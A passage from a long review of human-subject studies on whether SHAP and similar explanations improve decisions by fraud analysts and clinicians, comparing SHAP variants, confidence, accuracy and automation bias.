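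An explanation might still save an analyst from reading all 112 details of a transaction. When Martin and colleagues removed the transaction data and gave the program only the score and the SHAP explanation, the regret was 9.7%, not significantly worse than with everything. With LIME, removing the data raised the regret from 10.3% to 15.2%. In the second fraud study, the explanation was added to an already full screen. In interviews afterward, the analysts said they wanted the explanation to be used to make the important details more prominent, and they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

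The analysts may also have had little more to gain from the score. The retailer's system automatically approved payments that scored below 500 out of 1,000 and declined those above 617, so most of the cases that reached the analysts fell in the narrow band where the score didn't settle the decision. On the transactions from the score-only condition, the model alone had a regret of 13.3%, compared with 9.2% for the analysts, though the intervals overlap. Persuading people to follow a model more closely is unlikely to help when they already do at least as well as the model.

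### What three analysts can and can't establish

The second study had only three analysts, but they were all the analysts available for this work, and it randomly assigned 500 transactions to each condition. It therefore gives a fair picture of how these analysts handled this retailer's payments. That is close to the evidence the retailer needs to decide whether to add SHAP to the screen.

The data are much weaker evidence about other analysts. Each of the three analysts made about a third of the decisions, so one person's habits could shape the result for a whole condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts and for transaction value, and SHAP still added about 16 seconds, so the delay wasn't just the result of one slow analyst reviewing more of the SHAP cases. But we can't tell from three analysts whether a fourth would slow down too, or whether beginners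 would benefit more from explanations than experts.

Both studies used the same analysts, so the different results can't come from having recruited better ones the second time. But the second study therefore isn't an independent test on new people, and the analysts had already seen hundreds of these explanations. Both studies also ran their stages in a fixed order, from the data alone to the score to the explanations, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparisons.

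The analysts said they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which they didn't get in the experiment. With months of feedback, they might learn when to consider an explanation, or they might stop looking at explanations. A later experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional analysts, and also found higher confidence without better accuracy.

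## Eight versions of SHAP tested on fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the version of SHAP people see matters, because software can calculate SHAP values in several ways that give different bars for the same prediction.

### What each version fills in

The eight versions in the study differ in what the software puts in place of features it treats as absent, or unknown:

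| Version | What replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely |
| Marginal | Values from another case, picked at random |
| Joint-marginal | A value from a random case, picked separately for each feature |
| Conditional | Values from cases that resemble this one in the known features |
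| Counterfactual | Values from an altered copy of this case that gets a different prediction |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range |

Suppose a model starts at a 10% risk of default, then adds 10 points for late rent and 20 points for a missed card payment. An applicant with both problems gets 40%. Of ten other applicants, four have both problems, four have neither, one has only late rent, and one has only a missed card payment. Three ways of filling in absent features give three different charts:

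| Absent features filled in with | Base value | Late rent | Missed card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, meaning no problem | 10% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Values from other applicants | 25% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Values from similar applicants | 25% | 6.5 points | 8.5 points |

The last row differs from the one above it because the two problems tend to occur together. Half of the applicants have missed a card payment, but four of the five with late rent have missed one. So learning about the late rent makes a missed card payment more likely, and the expected prediction rises by 11 points, from 25% to 36%. If the missed card payment is already known, late rent adds only 2 points. The average of the two increases is 6.5 points.

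The base value and bars add up to 40% in every row, so additivity is no reason to prefer one chart over another. The conditional version can even give a bar to a feature that the model doesn't use. If late rent added nothing to the prediction, the marginal version would give it no bar, but the conditional version would give it 3 points because of its connection with card payments.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe a model that predicted death within five years without using body mass index. The conditional version of SHAP still treated body mass index as important. They argue that the right choice between the conditional and marginal versions depends on the purpose. In a test with real loan data, they set the features with the largest SHAP values to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when the SHAP values came from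 the marginal version, so that version suits an applicant who wants to know what drives the bank's model. The conditional version was better at finding the genes behind a simulated drug response, where the model was only a means of studying the biology.

A zero baseline has a different problem, because the meaning of zero depends on how the data is coded. If the column in the loan example recorded "rent paid on time" instead of "late rent", this applicant would have a zero in it, the same as the baseline. The 10-point bar would then disappear, although the model's predictions hadn't changed. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give a similar example in which being male has either no effect or an effect of −10, depending on which sex is coded as zero.

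Counterfactual versions are meant for people who want a different result. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes comparing a rejected applicant with similar applicants who were accepted, instead of with everyone in the data.

People reading a SHAP chart are unlikely to know which version of SHAP produced it. TreeSHAP, a common method for models made of decision trees, has one form that calculates marginal SHAP values and another that approximates conditional ones. A developer could therefore change an analyst's chart by changing one setting.

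### Who took part and what they saw

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and fraud was one of five tasks. The others were predicting risk in pregnancy, credit risk in two sets of financial data, and whether someone's income was above a threshold. Participants knew more about machine learning than most reviewers would. Eighteen rated their knowledge of it as high, and 25 had come across Shapley values. But only 10% to 38%, depending on the dataset, said they knew the subject of the task.

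For each case, participants saw the model's score and how it ranked among other cases. Below this, they saw four SHAP bars and short text reasons generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up all the case's details. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. All eight versions had the same layout and differed only in the bars and the reasons. The study can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the text.

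The four bars covered most of the six features in the pregnancy data but few of the 54 in the fraud data. If the 3,735 reviews were split evenly, each version and the control would have about 415.

### Accuracy, time and clarity

The researchers reported most results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Someone who is right in 75% of cases has odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 1 would leave these odds unchanged, while a ratio of 1.5 would raise them to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The same ratio would raise someone who starts at 50% to 60%.

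In the next table, the odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. The time column shows how many times as long a typical decision took as one without an explanation. The 95% intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors:

| Version | Accuracy | Time | Clarity | Confidence |
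|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
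| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are wide. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, the interval would run from 71% to 84% for the joint-marginal version and from 61% to 77% for the marginal version. The study therefore rules out very large gains but could easily have missed a change of 5 points in either direction.

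Most versions had little effect on the typical decision time, but the zero baseline increased it by about 16% and the uniform version by about 11%. These were also two of the three versions that people found most confusing, so they may have spent some of the extra time working out what the bars meant. A zero baseline makes sense for a feature like missed payments, but not for a patient's blood pressure.

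People rated the joint-marginal version as the clearest, with an odds ratio of 1.52, compared with 0.57 for the zero baseline. If people marked half of all explanations clear on average, those ratios would mean they marked about 60% of joint-marginal explanations clear and about 36% of zero-baseline ones. The marginal version had an odds ratio of only 1.18, although the researchers found that it and the joint-marginal version tend to rank features similarly. Some of the difference between the marginal and joint-marginal ratings could be chance.

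### Did confidence rise "consistently"?

According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". This fairly describes the direction of the effect, since all eight odds ratios are above 1, but the size varies a lot. If people chose "strong" for 30% of cases without an explanation, they would choose it for about 40% with the conditional version and 30% with the uniform one.

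Only the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions clearly raised confidence. The interval for the filtered conditional version barely excludes 1, which is weak evidence when eight versions were tested. In the paper's conclusion, the claim is that "several" versions raised confidence, which is more careful than the claim in its abstract. The marginal version, which much of the available software calculates, had no clear effect.

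The uniform version works a bit like the random explanations in the second fraud study. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase users' satisfaction, whatever their quality. Confidence didn't follow that pattern in either fraud study. People saw the same kind of chart with the same layout, but in some conditions they were no more confident than without it.

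Calculating SHAP values for each case would have been too slow for a live payment system, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them. They checked how often the estimated chart had the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation. The two matched 80% to 90% of the time for six of the versions, but only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, the two versions that raised confidence most.

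The researchers describe the estimates as highly accurate, which seems generous for these two. People may have gained confidence from charts that often had the wrong feature at the top. The errors probably didn't cause that confidence, since the mean baseline had a similar effect and matched 83% of the time. But we can't be sure that exact conditional or counterfactual charts would have the same effect.

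The paper recommends the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but it also warns designers about the conditional version because it raises confidence without improving accuracy. These results best support the joint-marginal version, though the evidence that it is clearer comes from a single yes-or-no rating.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

Testing explanations on people is expensive, so researchers often score them by computer instead. For example, a deletion test removes features in the explanation's order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. An insertion test puts the features back in the same order and measures how quickly confidence rises. If the explanation has identified the features that matter, confidence should change early in both tests.

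The zero baseline did best on the deletion test and the filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test, but people found these two versions the most confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared scores and ratings case by case, adjusting for difficulty and experience, and found that none of the standard measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence.

The automatic scores still have a use. A deletion test checks whether the chart describes the model, and a correct description of a strange model may well be confusing. The problem comes when a developer uses the scores to decide which chart people will understand.

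Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. An explanation is sparse if a few features account for most of it, and designers often assume that this makes it easier to use. The researchers measured sparsity by dividing the sum of the sizes of the SHAP values by the square root of the sum of their squares. A lower number means a sparser explanation. For example, a single value of 10 gives 1, while four values of 5 give 20 ÷ 10 = 2.

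The researchers take the result to mean that people were less confident with sparser explanations. But if they used the raw number in their analysis, a negative association would mean people were more confident with them. Comparing whole versions doesn't settle which is right. The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and came fourth of eight for confidence. The two least sparse were the conditional version, which had the highest confidence, and the uniform version, which had the lowest. Participants also saw only four bars, so they couldn't tell how much of the explanation was spread over the remaining features. This evidence is too weak to justify adding bars to a chart.

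Other experiments have found weak links between automatic scores and people's responses. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how an AI would classify a curve. The researchers highlighted the part of the curve that had decided the classification, but varied the accuracy of the highlighting so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. People's predictions were right 69%, 62%, 54% and 52% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. An explanation method that improved from 55% to 70% would score much better on an automatic test but would have made almost no difference to these participants' predictions.

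The best automatic measure can also depend on the topic. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven measures with 167 people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. People preferred explanations that changed fewer features when the predictions were about whether mushrooms were poisonous, and explanations that changed more of the features with large SHAP values when they were about obesity. No measure matched the ratings well for heart disease. The study had at most 30 explanations per topic, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a measure meant to replace human ratings should have a strong relationship with them.

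### Whether higher confidence means automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the rise in confidence poses a serious risk of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The researchers looked for it by comparing confidence with accuracy, but that doesn't show whether people followed the model more often when it was wrong.

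Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. With the score alone, a reviewer follows 12 of the wrong predictions and feels strongly confident in 30 decisions. With a chart, the reviewer follows the same 12 but feels strongly confident in 40 decisions. Confidence has risen without any rise in accuracy or over-reliance. Over-reliance can also rise without changing accuracy, as in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases. The published results fit either possibility.

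The odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's error grew, with an odds ratio of 0.19 on the researchers' scale. Some people probably followed the model when it was wrong, though the cases a model gets wrong may also be hard for people. This result combines all the conditions, so we can't tell from it whether explanations made the problem worse. People were also less confident when the model was uncertain or wrong, which suggests they were still paying attention to the case.

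A much better test of the warning would be to count how often participants followed wrong predictions with and without each version. The researchers have released the individual reviews, so someone could do this.

Higher confidence could still do harm if more confident analysts ask for help less often. This study couldn't test that because participants had no option to escalate a case. In the second fraud study, the three analysts could escalate cases, and they escalated slightly more with SHAP than with the score alone, even though they were more confident with SHAP.

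Five of the paper's seven authors list Feedzai, the fraud-detection company whose staff also worked on the first fraud study. Feedzai sells these systems and would presumably have preferred to find that explanations improve decisions, so its interests give no obvious reason to doubt the accuracy result. Those interests did affect which versions of SHAP the study covered. The researchers left out versions that use knowledge of causes, partly because these are too slow for live payment systems.

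### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy without using SHAP. They had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then see an AI's answer, and then see an explanation of it. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but confidence barely changed. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, while confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The explanation always came last, so extra time with the puzzle could explain some of the increase in confidence.

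Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 with or without explanations. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made parole decisions with an AI's help. Explanations didn't significantly change their confidence or how often they agreed with the AI (59% without explanations and 57% with them).

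Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by recording what people decide before they see the model's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The rate at which experts gave up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI was about 7%.

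Experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but those who had been more confident when working alone relied on it less. A high confidence rating collected only at the end therefore can't show whether a reviewer trusts the model or their own judgement. The experiment didn't compare the AI's estimates with and without explanations, so the 7% can't be attributed to the explanations.

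The participants' jobs may matter as well. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those they do at work, and the evidence of bias was weaker in the other studies that did so. Most of the reviewers in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study were not subject experts, so their extra confidence may not be a good guide to how five professional fraud analysts, or a whole department of them, would behave with real payments.

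## Doctors: whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction

Doctors might get more out of an explanation than reviewers who don't know the subject, because they can judge whether the model's reasons make medical sense. A team including Lundberg and Lee, who gave SHAP its name, tested this with anaesthesiologists in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017). They used records from about 53,000 operations to build Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) in patients under general anaesthesia.

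Prescience compares a patient's odds of hypoxaemia with the typical odds and explains the difference with SHAP values. In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the typical odds. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4 and the remaining features together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. The SHAP values are in log-odds, and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so doctors can read these multipliers instead.

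### Five anaesthesiologists and recorded operations

Five anaesthesiologists looked at recorded data from 198 patients about to have surgery and from 523 moments during operations. For each case, they estimated the risk of hypoxaemia relative to a normal risk. In about half the cases they saw only the patient's data, and in the rest they also saw Prescience's prediction and the SHAP values. No doctor saw the same case both ways.

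The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a case that led to hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Who made the estimate | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with patient data only | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with the prediction and SHAP values | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience by itself | 0.83 | 0.81 |

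The doctors did much better with the system (p < 0.0001 for both tasks), but we can't tell how much of the gain came from the SHAP values. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised the study for having no condition in which doctors saw only the score. A doctor who ignored the SHAP values and moved each estimate toward Prescience's would also have improved.

The doctors scored 0.76 before surgery with both the prediction and the SHAP values, but we can't tell from the published results whether the SHAP values helped. If the doctors would have scored 0.72 with the prediction alone, the SHAP values added 0.04. If they would have scored 0.76, the SHAP values added nothing, and if they would have scored 0.80, the SHAP values made them worse. Even the last case is plausible, since doctors who just copied the prediction would have scored 0.83. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors moved away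 from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

The researchers also estimated that if anaesthesiologists in the United States now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia episodes, they might anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more episodes a year. The researchers think many of these episodes may be preventable, because 20% of the prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls.

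That last step treats the SHAP values as if they showed what causes hypoxaemia. For example, the model predicted a higher risk for patients receiving a lot of oxygen, which the researchers suggest could reflect how ill those patients already were. An anaesthesiologist who took the SHAP value for oxygen as advice might turn the oxygen down.

### A trial with real patients

A later trial tested a similar display during real operations. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the display, which showed clinicians the predicted probability of each complication and the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values. The comparison group didn't see the display. The researchers chose this comparison because it was closer to current practice, and it suits a hospital deciding whether to install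 the whole system. But like the Prescience study, the trial can't show whether the explanation added anything to the prediction.

The results are in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024). Working remotely, 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists reviewed the records of 5,071 patients and rated each one's risk of death and of kidney injury after surgery:

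| Outcome | AUC without the display | AUC with the display | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Kidney injury within 7 days | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but the clinicians agreed with the model more when they had the display. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa, rose from 0.62 without the display to 0.75 with it for death, and from 0.54 to 0.79 for kidney injury.

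Fritz and colleagues decided beforehand that a gain of 0.07 would be large enough to matter in practice. Both intervals include that value, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The interval for death is so wide, despite the thousands of patients, because only 98 of them died.

### Survival estimates with an invented explanation

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) did include a score-only condition. The participants were 32 doctors, 21 of them residents, from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of a large hospital in Vienna. Each doctor had up to four hours to read the paper records of 59 critically ill patients and estimate each patient's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care. After making each estimate, the doctor saw a computer's estimate and then gave a final one.

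The researchers told the doctors that two independent AI systems were giving the advice, only one of which gave explanations, but both showed the same estimate for a given patient, based on a formula for predicting deaths from COVID-19. The explanation was a graphic that ranked factors by importance, but some of the factors were fictional and all the values were random. So the doctors didn't see SHAP values, and they couldn't have learned anything true from the graphic about how the system reached its estimate. The graphic was more like the placebo explanations in the second fraud study.

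| Measure (median) | No explanation | Explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.115 |
| Trust recalled later, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 0.007 |

Doctors gave the explained advice slightly less weight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Across both systems, their estimates moved a median of 4 percentage points closer to the advice. The estimates didn't change in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice. The study was designed to detect a difference of 0.2 in the weight of advice, so it could have missed a small effect.

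A 4-point change in a doctor's survival estimate can matter for a borderline patient. Laxar and colleagues estimated that doctors admitted half of the patients whose chance of survival they put at about 51%, and that each extra point multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16. If doctors base the decision on the estimate, raising it by 4 points would raise such a patient's chance of admission from 50% to about 64%. The researchers didn't report whether the advice made the survival estimates more accurate.

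At the end of the session, the doctors rated their overall trust in the software at 4 out of 10. The separate ratings in the table came from a follow-up in February 2023, 8 to 14 months later, and only from doctors who still remembered the systems. They recalled trusting the explained system more, although they hadn't followed it more. Some may have based their ratings on which kind of system deserves more trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), clinicians also reported more trust in a model after seeing feature attributions, counterfactual explanations or rules.

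Experience made no clear difference to how much the doctors relied on the advice. The median weight of advice was 0.37 for residents and 0.25 for board-certified doctors (p = 0.33). The doctors got faster with practice, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but their reliance on the advice didn't increase. These times combine both systems, so we don't know whether the explanation slowed anyone down.

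### Drug doses for patients with sepsis

Estimating survival is different from choosing a treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) and fluid through a drip for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

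After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 of 24 patients on a computer. The doctors saw every patient's data, and for some patients they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

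The AI system sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested doses for each group. The explanation showed why a patient seemed typical of the group by listing the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A SHAP chart would instead have shown how much each feature raised or lowered the suggested dose.

This table shows how far the average dose differed from the dose doctors chose with the patient's data alone:

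| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 s |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 s |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 s |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 s |

The AI's advice significantly changed both doses, with or without an explanation, but the explanation made almost no difference. The 5 ml gap between the two AI conditions is small compared with the changes in dose, though Nagendran and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, so the explanation may still have had a modest effect. The changes from seeing other doctors' doses weren't statistically significant. The figures ignore whether a dose went up or down, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some difference even if nobody used the advice.

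It's also unclear whether the doses got better, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient with sepsis. A good explanation might lead one doctor to follow a suggestion and another to reject it, and the average shift wouldn't show either effect.

The doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness: 2.22 out of 5 from those still in training and 1.97 from senior doctors. These ratings didn't predict how closely a doctor followed advice that came with an explanation. Some doctors commented that the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible, and wording the explanation in clinical language wouldn't necessarily fix that.

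Doctors' years of experience were only weakly related to how closely they followed the AI. There was no association for fluid. For the vasopressor, more experienced doctors chose doses very slightly closer to the AI's, but the correlation, with a magnitude of 0.09, was too weak to matter in practice.

### Looking at explanations when the advice is unsafe

An explanation might help doctors reject bad advice even if it doesn't persuade them to follow good advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in a simulated intensive-care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse.

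Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Each assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw a recommendation presented as an AI's and could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low.

Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen:

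- a description in words of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the AI
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

None of these was a SHAP chart, although the list of important features comes closest.

Doctors' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). They rested on the explanations an average of 94 times for unsafe advice and 75 times for safe advice, and the researchers found no clear difference. The researchers conclude that the recommendation itself attracted almost all of the extra attention.

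That conclusion may be too strong. If 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra looks. The researchers also calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. So the study found no good evidence that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but it doesn't show that doctors ignored them.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported the decisions of all 38 doctors in the simulation, including those without usable eye-tracking data. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones from going automatically to the patient. If we also count requests for a senior colleague's opinion, the figure for unsafe recommendations is 92%.

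The explanations probably weren't the main reason. They were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of a case, so even a careful reader could learn little from them about which version they were seeing. The doctors had also chosen their own doses first and could see that the AI's were very different. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments handled an inflated price better when they had already settled on a price of their own.

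Doctors who stop an unsafe dose may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how much of the gap between their own planned dose and the AI's doctors closed after seeing the advice, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Because unsafe doses were extreme, closing the same share of the gap could mean a much larger change in treatment. For example, a doctor might reject the AI's advice to double a drug dose but still raise it more than they had planned.

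Both groups of results have the same limitation as the Prescience study, because no doctor saw the unsafe doses without explanations.

A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, said they would open an explanation only if the AI's risk estimate disagreed with their own. This approach is sensible and would save time, but confirmation bias could lead a clinician who already disagrees to look only for flaws. It would also miss cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

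Doctors who reject extreme doses may still miss subtler errors. A bad choice of antidepressant, for example, is much harder to spot than a huge dose of a vasopressor. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) tested correct and incorrect antidepressant recommendations with different forms of explanation. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, the explanations didn't protect clinicians from the poor recommendations.

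### Recent comparisons with the prediction alone

In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Without the prediction-only condition, readers could have credited the map with the full 6-point gain, although accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction alone. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. It is a kind of feature attribution in which the features are pixels, but these maps came from a method called SmoothGrad, not SHAP.

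The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the maps for 0.8. The maps prompted some surgeons to change their decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

The best recent result in favour of explanations comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed images with an AI's prediction alone and with the prediction plus an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which counts melanomas and harmless lesions equally, rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

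This is a direct test of what an explanation adds, and the gain could matter because a missed case of the disease can be fatal. But the explanations were about images, so the result may not apply to SHAP charts. An explanation of an image can show a dermatologist a detail they hadn't noticed. A SHAP chart usually lists measurements already in the patient's record, although it could still draw attention to one of them.

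*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested a display closer to a SHAP chart, which listed how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases with this display, 45% with figures on the AI's general performance, and 40% with similar examples. The differences between these AI displays weren't statistically significant. All three percentages were higher than the 30% with an ordinary clinical score, so using AI may have led to more testing whatever the explanation.

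A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), also found mixed effects. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. The review found that clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their decisions became substantially worse when the AI was wrong.

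Researchers in anaesthesiology have kept using SHAP without settling the question that the Prescience study left open. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes SHAP as the field's dominant explanation method and notes a lack of evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. A trial like the one with 5,071 surgical patients could provide some of this evidence if it added a third group of clinicians who saw the probabilities without the Shapley values. It would probably need many more patients, because the original trial couldn't precisely estimate even the effect of the whole display, and the explanation's part of that effect is likely to be smaller.

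## Clinicians: SHAP charts compared with explanations in words

A doctor who sees a SHAP chart still has to work out whether the model's reasons make medical sense. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, a paper on a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concluded that clinicians didn't understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. Putting the reasons into words might help if the chart is the obstacle.

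### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three ways of presenting a computer system's advice to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products for patients before surgery. The advice came as a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The clinicians worked from vignettes (short written cases), six for each format. They made a decision about the patient, saw the advice, and decided again. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour any format.

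This table gives the average scores. The usability figures are the study's own, and the others are approximate averages calculated from its separate results for residents, fellows and faculty:

| Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
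| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.32 | 68.53 | 72.74 |

With the result alone, clinicians moved about halfway from their first decision to the system's advice. With SHAP and the clinical explanation, they moved nearly three quarters of the way. The researchers concluded that the clinical explanation increased acceptance compared with either other version.

The usability score combines ten ratings of the system. The more explanation the system gave, the more clinicians said they would like to use it often (2.97, 3.63 and 4.08 out of 5), but their ratings of how complex and cumbersome it was barely changed. The extra explanation doesn't seem to have bothered them, at least over a few vignettes.

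The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret. The questionnaire is about an explanation, and the first version didn't have one, so a low score was almost inevitable. Clinicians who had already seen the fullest version may also have rated the version without one more harshly by comparison.

Clinicians who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept the advice more. But the results for surgical departments show that ratings can rise without much change in behaviour:

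| Department | Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | Trust | 25.05 | 28.95 | 30.90 | < 0.001 |
| Surgical | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Emergency | Trust | 24.50 | 29.29 | 31.36 | < 0.001 |
| Emergency | Weight of advice | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |

Trust rose about as much among surgical staff as among medical and emergency staff, but surgical staff followed the advice only slightly more. They may have had firmer views about how much blood an operation needs. The groups were small, so the study could also have missed a real effect on surgical staff.

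### Whether more acceptance means better decisions

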